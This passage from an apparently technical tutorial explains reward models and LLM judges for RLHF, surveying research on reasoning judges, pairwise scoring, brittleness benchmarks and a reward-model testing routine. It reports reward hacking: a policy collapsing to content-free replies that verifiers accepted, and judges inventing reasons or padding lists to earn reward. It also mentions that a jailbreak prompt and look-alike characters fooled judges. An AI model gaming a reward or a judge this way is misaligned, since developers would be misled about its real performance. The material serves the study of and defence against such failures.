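A better test is whether the reward model improves a policy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, then trained it by reinforcement learning with different reward models. Its average score on four chat tests was 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 40.9 after training with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 31.6 after training with the company's previous model of the same size. Language models grade these tests, so part of the gain could reflect the graders' biases, but the comparison shows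 that reinforcement learning with a weak reward model can make a policy worse.

The results provide less evidence about essays and advice than the size of the dataset suggests. Creative writing made up 4.1 percent of the prompts and advice 10.9 percent, while information requests and coding made up over 70 percent. Raters also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. When the team mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, the reward models tended to pick up superficial cues such as formatting.

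The scalar design is also a disadvantage on harder problems. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise the correct answer, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.6 percent on coding and 75.5 percent on reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that can work through a problem before it chooses, scored 100 and 89.8 percent at its highest effort setting.

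## Using a language model as the judge

A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers by writing text. Developers keep its ordinary output layer, give it a prompt with one or more answers, and ask for a verdict such as "7 out of 10" or "A is better". A program extracts the verdict and converts it into a reward. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, which a scalar reward model can't do because it outputs only a number. Given two answers about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, a reasoning judge might write that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, find that only one answer mentions this, and prefer that answer.

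Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, was an early use of model-written feedback. People wrote a list of principles, and a language model applied them in place of human raters. Researchers then began prompting general-purpose models to act as judges, and later fine-tuned models on examples of good judgements. In 2025 several groups trained judges by reinforcement learning.

### Making judgement a checkable task

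Developers can check a judge's verdict on two answers if the pair already has a label saying which is better. The judge reads both answers, reasons and picks one, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the pick matches the label. GRPO then makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more probable. This is RLVR with the judge as the policy, and nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. For short stories, though, a "correct" verdict is only one that agrees with whoever labelled the pair.

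For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced labels without human raters. Of their 22,000 pairs, 17,000 started from real user requests. A language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse one of the pair. A question about ibuprofen might become one about paracetamol, which yields a fluent answer to the wrong question. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, with an incorrect solution as the worse answer. Such pairs are easy to produce, but a judge trained on them probably learns more about spotting answers that miss the request than about telling good writing from adequate writing.

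Judges that compare pairs of answers often have a position bias, so their verdict can change when the two answers swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore put both orders of each pair into the same training batch. In one version, they gave the reward only if the judge was right in both orders.

They also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, from 0 to 10. They had no labels for single answers, so they had the judge score the two answers of a pair separately and rewarded it when the better answer got the higher score.

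### DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for each prompt. Constitutional AI used principles fixed in advance, and a list that suits safety questions may be of little use for judging a poem.

A small experiment showed that the quality of the principles matters. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the open model Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer 59.1 percent of the time without principles, 64.0 percent with principles it had written itself, and 68.0 percent with filtered principles from GPT-4o. The filter used the correct labels to keep only principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, so the last figure is optimistic. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

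The team then trained Gemma-2-27B to write better ones, in two stages:

1. In the fine-tuning stage, the model wrote principles, a critique based on them, and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. The team discarded outputs that failed to put the best answer first, along with prompts that the model always got right.
2. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model earned +1 if the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. This stage used 237,000 examples.

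DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times. Each run shuffles the answers and produces new principles, and an answer's final score is the sum of its scores from all runs. Two answers that tie at 7 in one run might end up with 29 and 26 after four. A scalar reward model returns the same score every time, so repeating it adds no information. The team also trained a second reward model to predict which runs were sound, and counted only the half it rated higher.

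Average accuracy on four sets of comparisons was 67.9 percent with one run, 70.6 percent with eight and 71.0 percent with 32. Dropping the weaker half of the 32 runs raised it to 72.8 percent. Most of the gain from repetition came from the first eight runs, and dropping the weaker runs added more than the other 24 did.

### What the reasoning adds

Both teams tested their judges on PPE. One part of this benchmark contains people's choices between chatbot answers, and the other contains answers to tasks with a known solution, mostly in mathematics, science and code. The table also includes a scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM, using the same data as far as possible.

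| Model | Human preferences | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, before J1 training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1, 70 billion parameters | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with filter | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek's scalar reward model | 68.3% | 66.7% |

J1 training added 7.2 points on tasks with a known solution and only 0.4 on human preferences. The scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered runs. DeepSeek-GRM scored higher overall because it did much better on the other two benchmarks. On one of them, RMB, it scored 69.0 percent and the scalar model scored 57.9 percent.

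*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a similar reasoning judge, which is instructed to classify each prompt as chat or reasoning. For a chat prompt, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies it and compares the answers against it. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself before choosing the better answer. The team first fine-tuned ordinary chat models on 8,700 judgements written by stronger models, but skipped this step for models that could already reason. They then trained both types of model with rewards of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

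One 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.8 percent on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style misleads a reward model, and 74.1 percent on the code part. The best earlier models had scored 73 percent on mathematics and 63 percent on code. On the older RewardBench, which contains more ordinary conversation, it scored 90.9 percent, while the best scalar model scored 95.1 percent.

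Written reasoning therefore helps most when the judge can work through a problem step by step, such as by recalculating a sum or tracing a program. A judge has no equivalent procedure for deciding which of two stories is more moving. For tasks like that, these results give little reason to expect a reasoning judge to agree with people more often than a good scalar model does.

### One answer at a time, or several

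A judge can score each answer alone or compare answers, and this choice determines how many times it has to run. Comparing every pair in a group of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 calls. Developers can avoid most of these calls by choosing one answer as a pivot and comparing the rest with it, or by comparing every answer with a fixed set of anchors, which are reference answers prepared before training.

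| Method | Calls for eight answers | With both orders of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 8 | not needed |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 56 |
| Compare with one pivot from the group | 7 | 14 |
| Compare with five fixed anchors | 40 | 80 |

Each call also takes much more compute than producing a scalar score. J1's pairwise judges generated about 500 tokens per verdict, and its judge that scored single answers generated 300 to 400. A DeepSeek-R1 training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. At that size, comparing every pair of answers to the same question would take 3,840 calls and nearly two million tokens, while scoring each answer separately would take 512 calls.

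J1 allows a fair comparison of accuracy between judges that compare two answers and judges that score one answer at a time, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained both kinds on the same pairs. On PPE's tasks with known solutions, the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge picked the better answer in both presentation orders 39.1 percent of the time. The judge that scored single answers gave the better one a higher score 53.8 percent of the time.

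This measure puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage. A verdict that flips with the order of the answers amounts to a tie, and the pairwise judge's verdicts flipped on 36.8 percent of pairs, while the single-answer judge gave equal scores on only 9.4 percent. If a tie earns half a point, the single-answer judge scores 58.5, compared with the pairwise judge's average accuracy of 58.8 over the two orders. For the 70-billion-parameter versions, the figures are 71.9 and 72.6. The two formats were about equally accurate, but the pairwise judge was less consistent.

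Comparing answers is likely to be more reliable than scoring them singly when they are close in quality and no clear standard exists. A judge that scores one story at a time has to set its own scale for what separates a 6 from a 7, and that scale may change between calls. If it sees two stories together, it can look for differences between them. In J1, pairwise judges that gave scores left wider gaps between better and worse answers than the single-answer judge did. Whole-number scores out of 10 also tie often, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same score. Single-answer scoring makes more sense when each answer can be checked against explicit requirements, or when comparisons would take too much compute.

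Comparisons produce wins and losses, which developers still have to convert into rewards. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks the answers through a tournament and uses the formula

reward = 1 − rank / (n − 1)

where the best answer has rank 0. With eight answers the rewards are 1, 0.86, 0.71 and so on down to 0. The steps are equal however close the answers are, so doubtful differences again count as much as clear ones.

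### Comparison in creative writing

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a pairwise judge to train a model on creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They built the judge from the base model Qwen3-32B. From 30,000 human-labelled pairs of texts, they kept about 10,000 in which a scalar reward model gave the two texts clearly different scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote example judgements for a sample of these, and the team used only the pairs it judged correctly with the texts in both orders. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. The judge writes principles for each pair, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each text.

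To train the writer, the team picked one answer at random from each group as the pivot. Answers that beat the pivot got an advantage of +1 and the rest got −1, with no further normalisation. This method takes little compute but is coarse. If the pivot is the third best of eight, the fourth best gets the same −1 as the worst. The team also skipped prompts whose verdicts were too one-sided, such as 13 to 3 in a group of 16, because comparing answers with an unusually strong or weak pivot gives little information about them.

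The judge was not very accurate. It agreed with human labels on 57.5 percent of creative-writing pairs, where guessing would give 50, and a scalar reward model trained on the team's full set of 200,000 pairs managed 64.7. Yet the writer trained with the judge did better on the team's own test:

| Writer, all from Qwen3-32B-Base | Team's own test | WritingBench | Average length | Length of self-praise and explanation |
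|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.23 | 6.89 | – | – |
| Trained with the scalar reward model | 2.83 | 8.87 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained with the pairwise judge | 3.84 | 8.29 | 1,292 | 58 |

WritingBench, a public benchmark, ranks the two trained writing models in the opposite order. Jia and colleagues discount this result because the model trained on scalar rewards had begun to produce largely unreadable text, which WritingBench still scored highly. Their own test is also weak because its scores come from another reward model that they trained on answers to the same test prompts.

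Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared two other models, trained in the same two ways from a fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, raters preferred the judge-trained model 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, and called the other 120 ties. A margin of ten could easily be due to chance. The experiment also changed both the training algorithm and the reward, so it can't show how much of any gain came from the judge. Its best-supported findings are that the pairwise reward encouraged padding less, and that a judge with modest accuracy can still train a policy if the judge's errors are hard to exploit.

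Jia and colleagues drew the pivot from the current group because an older answer would soon become too easy to beat. *Tournament Style RL* instead uses anchors, a small set of answers ranging from poor to good that developers collect and rank before training. The judge compares each new answer with every anchor, and the answer's score is the share of these comparisons it wins. With five anchors, an answer that beats three scores 0.6, and one mistaken verdict changes the score by only 0.2.

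The method clearly outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. Subjective tasks include writing stories and jokes, giving supportive advice and designing web pages.

Fixed anchors also make scores comparable over time. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) holds its tournaments among the policy's own answers and warns that its reward curve cannot show whether training has converged, because the opponents keep changing. With fixed anchors, a rising average means that the policy is beating more of the same texts, according to the judge. But a policy that beats every anchor scores 1 on every answer and stops learning, so the best anchors have to be hard to beat.

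### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A correct verdict is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a correct answer to a mathematics problem, because a judge that picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, while a flawed derivation rarely produces the right number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, attribute the problem to the small number of possible verdicts. If the longer answer is better in 65 percent of the training pairs, a judge can earn 65 percent of the possible reward by always choosing it and inventing reasons to fit. Training then reinforces those reasons along with the verdict.

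Three papers from 2026 tried to reward the judge's reasoning as well. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-GRM, a judge that lists criteria, decides which answer wins on each, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model, the probe, compares the two answers on a single criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge earns extra reward for the share of criteria on which it agrees with the probe. For example, if the judge prefers the longer of two answers about ibuprofen and also credits it with better safety advice, it loses reward when the probe finds the shorter answer safer. During training, the judge also gets guidance from a good reference list, so that it learns which criteria to use.

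*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RightDiff, a method in which the judge first lists the differences between the two answers. It then separates the relevant differences from those of style and length, and builds its criteria from the relevant ones. The judge's reward multiplies a score for its verdict, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, by a measure of how much of a reference list of relevant differences it found.

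Both teams measured the effect on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences:

| Training of the judge | STEP-GRM: correct verdicts | STEP-GRM: correct on single criteria | RightDiff: correct verdicts | RightDiff: correct verdicts without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.8% | 58.6% | 74.5% | 10.8% |
| Then rewards for the verdict alone | 74.9% | 54.3% | 75.1% | 22.5% |
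| Then rewards for verdict and reasoning | 76.7% | 65.8% | 77.7% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the verdicts slightly more accurate but the reasons worse, which verdict accuracy alone would not have revealed. The two papers share a first author and a pool of training data, so they aren't fully independent confirmations. Language models also converted the human explanations into the reference evidence. The figures measure whether the written reasons match people's reasons, but a match doesn't prove that those reasons produced the verdict.

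A judge can also exploit a reward for reasoning. When the RightDiff team removed the limit on how many differences counted, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, since a longer list had more chances to match the reference.

EnGRICH makes more direct use of human explanations, which are scarce because they cost much more to collect than a choice between two answers. Li and colleagues had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. From the critiques they trained a helper model to list the key points that a good judgement of a given pair should cover, and to mark each as matched, missing or incorrect in what the judge wrote. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to

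2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched, one missing and one incorrect, the value is 4/7, or 0.57. An incorrect point costs more than a missing one, so it is safer for the judge to leave out a claim than to make a false one. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique. The helper also supplies key points for the 48,000 pairs that no one had explained, and developers no longer need it once training ends.

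With Qwen3-4B as the judge, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 65.9 percent after training on verdicts alone and 69.2 percent with EnGRICH. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 65.7 percent on LitBench and from 56.1 to 61.2 percent on WQ-Arena, two writing benchmarks.

Li and colleagues then used judges built on a larger model, Gemma3-12B, to train a small policy for 100 steps. On the creative-writing part of the chat test Arena-Hard, the policy scored 15.2 before training, 19.2 after training with the verdict-only judge and 21.4 after training with the EnGRICH judge. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the verdict-only judge lowered the policy's score from 84.8 to 83.7, while the EnGRICH judge raised it to 87.1. A language model grades Arena-Hard but not IFEval, so at least the IFEval gain cannot come from similar biases in the training judge and the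 grader.

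## Why reward models are brittle and how to test one

A reward model is brittle if its scores or rankings change when the input changes in ways that should not matter. It can agree with people on most pairs of answers and still reverse its choice when someone rewords both answers without changing their meaning. If it prefers the ibuprofen answer that mentions blood pressure, it should still prefer that answer when both answers say "pills" instead of "tablets". Brittleness is especially harmful in training, because training makes high-scoring wording more common whether or not that wording makes the answers better.

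Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, describe a strict and a weaker version of this requirement. In the strict version, a reworded prompt x̃ and answer ỹ should receive about the same score as the originals:

r(x, y) ≈ r(x̃, ỹ)

Requiring the score to stay the same whenever an answer's meaning does can be too strict. For example, putting ten quotation marks around an answer doesn't change its meaning but makes it look worse, so a slightly lower score is reasonable. A weaker version of the test applies the same kind of change to both answers in a pair and requires only that the better one still score higher. Most tests use this version, but it misses some problems because scores can change a lot without changing the order of two answers, and reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the differences.

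### Where brittleness comes from

Preference data contains many accidental patterns. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the qualities that make an answer better, such as accuracy and relevance, from features that merely accompany better answers in a particular dataset, such as length, formatting or flattery. The usual training loss ignores this distinction and trains the model to use any feature that helps predict the rater's choice. Suppose the more accurate answer in most pairs also has bullet points. A model that rewards bullet points will then fit the data nearly as well as one that rewards accuracy, and bullet points are much easier to detect. More data with the same pattern will not show which of the two the model has learned to reward.

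Preference datasets are also small, because human comparisons are expensive, and they cover only a small part of what a policy might write. As the policy changes during training, it may start writing answers unlike any in the dataset, and the data don't determine how the reward model will score those answers.

Developers can make both problems harder to see by tuning to a public benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) became the most widely used one for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer, and the benchmark measures how often a model scores the better answer higher. By the end of 2024 the best models scored 95 percent or more. But in every mathematics item, the right answer was in a LaTeX box, which marks final answers, while the wrong answer followed a heading that read "Answer", so a model could get these items right from the layout alone.

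### What small changes do to accuracy

Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench items and tested ten of its leading models. Seven were scalar reward models and three were judges, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Nine of the changes used fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Ten imitated everyday noise, such as typing errors and speech recognition mistakes, and nine were specific to code, mathematics or safety. The table gives the accuracy of three models before and after some of these changes:

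| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8B (scalar) | InternLM2, 20B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic, 70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 91 → 92% | 92 → 91% | 95 → 95% |
| Delete one word | 91 → 89% | 88 → 86% | 92 → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75% | 88 → 80% | 92 → 82% |
| Replace letters with look-alike characters | 90 → 59% | 88 → 53% | 92 → 59% |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73% | 94 → 95% | 97 → 83% |
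| Add "bad" comments to the right code and "good" comments to the wrong code | 93 → 22% | 96 → 56% | 99 → 42% |
| Add "bad" comments to both | 93 → 93% | 96 → 94% | 99 → 99% |

The mathematics result shows how much a benchmark score can depend on layout. Wu and colleagues put the wrong answer in the box and the right answer under the heading, without changing the mathematics. Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent. Across the ten models, the change in accuracy ranged from that drop to a gain of one point, so some models relied on the layout far more than others.

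The code comments had an even larger effect, although they do not change what a program does. Identical comments on both programs made almost no difference to these three models, so the misleading labels caused the drop, not the added text. But another scalar model improved from 70 to 91 percent when both programs had the "bad" comments. This is also a sign of brittleness, because an irrelevant comment should not help a model tell working code from broken code.

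Neither the size nor the type of model offered much protection against these changes. One jailbreak prompt, a text designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, cut the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 91 to 8 percent, while the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 91 to 96 percent on the same test. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who relies on the original benchmark can misjudge which model is best.

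Some of these changes are adversarial, such as look-alike Cyrillic letters, which a policy is unlikely to write by chance. Paraphrasing is closer to what happens in training. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have slightly changed the meaning of some, but they looked reasonable in small-scale manual checks. A drop of 8 to 16 points is too large to attribute to a few bad paraphrases.

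### Training for similar scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They used a dataset in which people had rated single answers, and a language model paraphrased each answer. If s is the human rating, y the answer and ỹ its paraphrase, the loss for one example is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term keeps an answer's score close to its rating, and the second, with a weight α of 10, penalises any gap between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase. If an answer has a rating of 3 and the model gives it 2.8 but gives its paraphrase 2.3, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5, so training mainly closes the gap between the two scores.

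| Type of item | Standard: original items | Standard: changed items | Paraphrase-trained: original items | Paraphrase-trained: changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The method lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. It raised accuracy on the changed items by 3 to 4 points in every category except safety, where accuracy fell by 2.2 points, probably because the training data had no safety examples. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop in accuracy between original and changed items shrank. For hard chat it roughly halved, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items, so accuracy on the changed items is a better guide to what the method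 achieved.

The benefit extended well beyond paraphrases. For hard chat, the average drop from all the other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. Using the paraphrases as extra rated examples, without the penalty, helped less.

The paraphrase-trained model was also more useful for improving a policy's answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, and separately fine-tuned a policy on the chosen answers. A language model acting as judge picked the results from the paraphrase-trained reward model up to 59 percent of the time. When they compared only answers of nearly equal length, the paraphrase-trained model won 57 and 58 percent of the best-of-64 comparisons but 52 percent after fine-tuning. Each test had 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52 percent could easily be due to chance.

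Srivastava and colleagues criticise paraphrase training because a rewrite can accidentally change the content, and because paraphrases don't reflect all the ways real answers differ. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question and rewrite an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better version marked as preferred. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and marked as a tie. Two answers about ibuprofen are equally useless as replies to a question about the French Revolution, so a preference between them must come from something like length or layout.

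With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and an open model to write the examples, Crome raised average accuracy from 60.0 to 67.9 percent on changed items and from 80.6 to 85.2 percent on the original RewardBench. Improving robustness therefore doesn't have to reduce ordinary accuracy. These figures come from a reconstruction of reWordBench and different training data, so they don't directly show that Crome is better than paraphrase training.

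### Accepting answers with no content

Model-based verifiers can be brittle even when they have a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many of them accept answers with no content. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing replies of fewer than 30 tokens, usually only a stock phrase introducing a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these replies correct.

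They then tested ten content-free answers on five sets of questions. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark for up to 24 percent of the problems and an answer with no visible characters for 36 percent. The next table gives the average acceptance rate across all the tests, the highest rate for any one answer on any one set, and agreement with people on ordinary answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

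| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ordinary verification examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. An ordinary accuracy test contains few answers like these, so it would not have revealed the fault. These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but we can't know without testing them.

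Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM, the retrained verifier, on 160,000 ordinary verification examples plus 20,000 in which the answer was only the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled as wrong. The added examples included none of the ten test answers. Most of the improvement over the untrained 7-billion-parameter model came from the ordinary examples, which reduced the average acceptance rate for the test answers from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. The added examples eliminated nearly all the remaining acceptances, with little change in the verifier's agreement with people.

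Asking the judge to reason first was an unreliable defence. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, average acceptance fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. Giving the judge only the answer and the reference, without the question, worked better. On school mathematics, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance from 87.6 percent to zero. A judge given the question may solve the problem itself and then match its own solution to the reference. The rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers match.

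### What a benchmark score predicts

A benchmark is useful to a developer if reward models that score well on it also produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper that introduced the PPE benchmark, found that among the leading models on RewardBench, higher scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor. About 70 percent of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users, which makes it less likely that reward models have trained on them. In most of the benchmark, a model has to pick one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The table compares a leading scalar model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model acting as a judge:

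| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often subtle | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is incorrect | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should refuse, or the reverse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
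| Focus | 495 | They are off topic or answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, while several other answers are equally right | 81.2 | 81.1 |

The ties domain tests for arbitrary preferences. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score higher than any wrong answer, and the score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the two right ones. A reward model that fails this test could train a policy to always answer "red".

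Malik and colleagues deliberately left out pairs in which the better answer is a matter of taste. A high score therefore suggests that a reward model can spot an essay that is off topic or contains mistakes, but is little evidence that the model can tell a good essay from a mediocre one.

They then tested whether benchmark scores predict results in use. For best-of-n selection, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Most of those tests cover subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and factual questions, so the correlation may be weaker for writing.

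Reinforcement learning gave a different result when Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had started from a different model than the policy, although both descended from the same base model. Results also fell when a reward model had learned from a different mix of prompts than the policy used in training. A reward model must therefore both score well and suit the policy, and Malik and colleagues recommend copying a leading reward model's training recipe instead of using the finished model.

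### Newer models

Later reward models have reduced some of these biases and reversed others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. They gave the models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often at both lengths. The oldest model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several newer ones chose it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the usual preference for length when selecting training data.

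All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with such an expression. Training a policy on these scores rewards it for sounding certain, whether or not it is right. The scores also depended on the order of the answer options, whether an answer agreed with the user, and whether it resembled the writing style of particular language models.

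Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward model. To correct for length, they averaged the model's internal activations over long correct answers and over short ones, took the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The method reduced the biases for length, confidence and answer order without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly on agreement with the user and sensitivity to writing style, which did not correspond to a single direction.

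Paraphrases remain a problem too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that rewrites the words that most affect a score until the ranking of two answers flips. It flipped rankings in two Skywork-Reward-V2 models that score 83 and 87 percent on RewardBench 2. The search looks for failures, so the result does not show how common they are in ordinary text. On a set of safety comparisons, a learned correction to the larger model's score repaired 81 percent of the flips caused by an added reassurance or warning, but only 21 percent of those caused by paraphrasing.

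Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A test on a fixed set of answers could not have revealed this, because the policy's answers changed in response to the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a similar shift.

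### A test routine

To test a reward model, the tester starts with a few hundred prompts of the kind the policy will receive, each with two answers, where several people agree which answer is better. The tester runs the reward model on the original pairs, runs it again after each change below, and counts every ranking that flips. Accuracy alone is not enough because flips in opposite directions offset each other. If 10 percent of rankings flip from right to wrong and 8 percent from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points although 18 percent of the rankings flipped.

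With a scalar reward model, it also helps to measure how far rewording an answer moves its score and compare that with the spread of scores among several answers to the same prompt. GRPO trains on that spread, so if rewording moves a score as far as the typical difference between two answers' scores, much of the training signal is noise.

1. **Paraphrase both answers.** Have a language model do the rewriting and a person check a sample for changes in meaning. Frequent flips indicate that the score depends on particular wording. Paraphrase training or more varied data may help.

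2. **Swap the formats.** Give the worse answer the headings, bullet points or answer box of the better one, and the reverse. If accuracy falls, the reward model has been using layout as a sign of quality, and its score on any benchmark with the same pattern is too high. The remedy is training data in which good and bad answers use the same formats equally often.

3. **Control the length.** *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the other answer. Low accuracy on these pairs indicates a bias towards long or heavily formatted answers. Test the opposite case as well, with pairs in which the longer answer is better, since newer models may penalise length. Simple counts can help to find the cause. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026)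 counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

4. **Submit empty and damaged answers.** Try blank answers, stock opening phrases and good answers to a different question. Each should score below every serious answer to the prompt, and a verifier should reject them all. Any that score well are an urgent problem, because a policy can learn to produce them very easily. A program can block blank answers, but the others call for training examples labelled as wrong. Then reverse a fact or break a step in a good answer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which tests reward models that score mathematical reasoning step by step, requires scores to fall substantially after such damage. This check is necessary because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would never react to a paraphrase or a change of format.

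5. **Use fresh answers from the policy.** Sample eight answers to each of 100 new prompts, and have people compare the highest-scoring answer with a random one without knowing which is which. If the highest-scoring answer wins fewer than about 60 of the 100 comparisons, the result could be chance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two policies, and measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside correctness. A reward model that handles the altered pairs well but fails here probably learned from answers too unlike the policy's own. It needs new comparisons of the policy's answers, and developers should repeat the test during training.

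## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a reward model

A reward model that passes every test in the routine above still makes some mistakes, and training tends to make them more frequent. Suppose it overrates one answer in a thousand because of a phrase that happened to accompany good answers in the preference data. A test on a few hundred fixed answers will probably miss this. During training, the policy occasionally uses the phrase, and each high score makes it more likely to do so again, until the phrase appears in one answer in a hundred, then one in ten. The reward model hasn't changed, but its average error has grown because the policy now writes more of the answers it misjudges.

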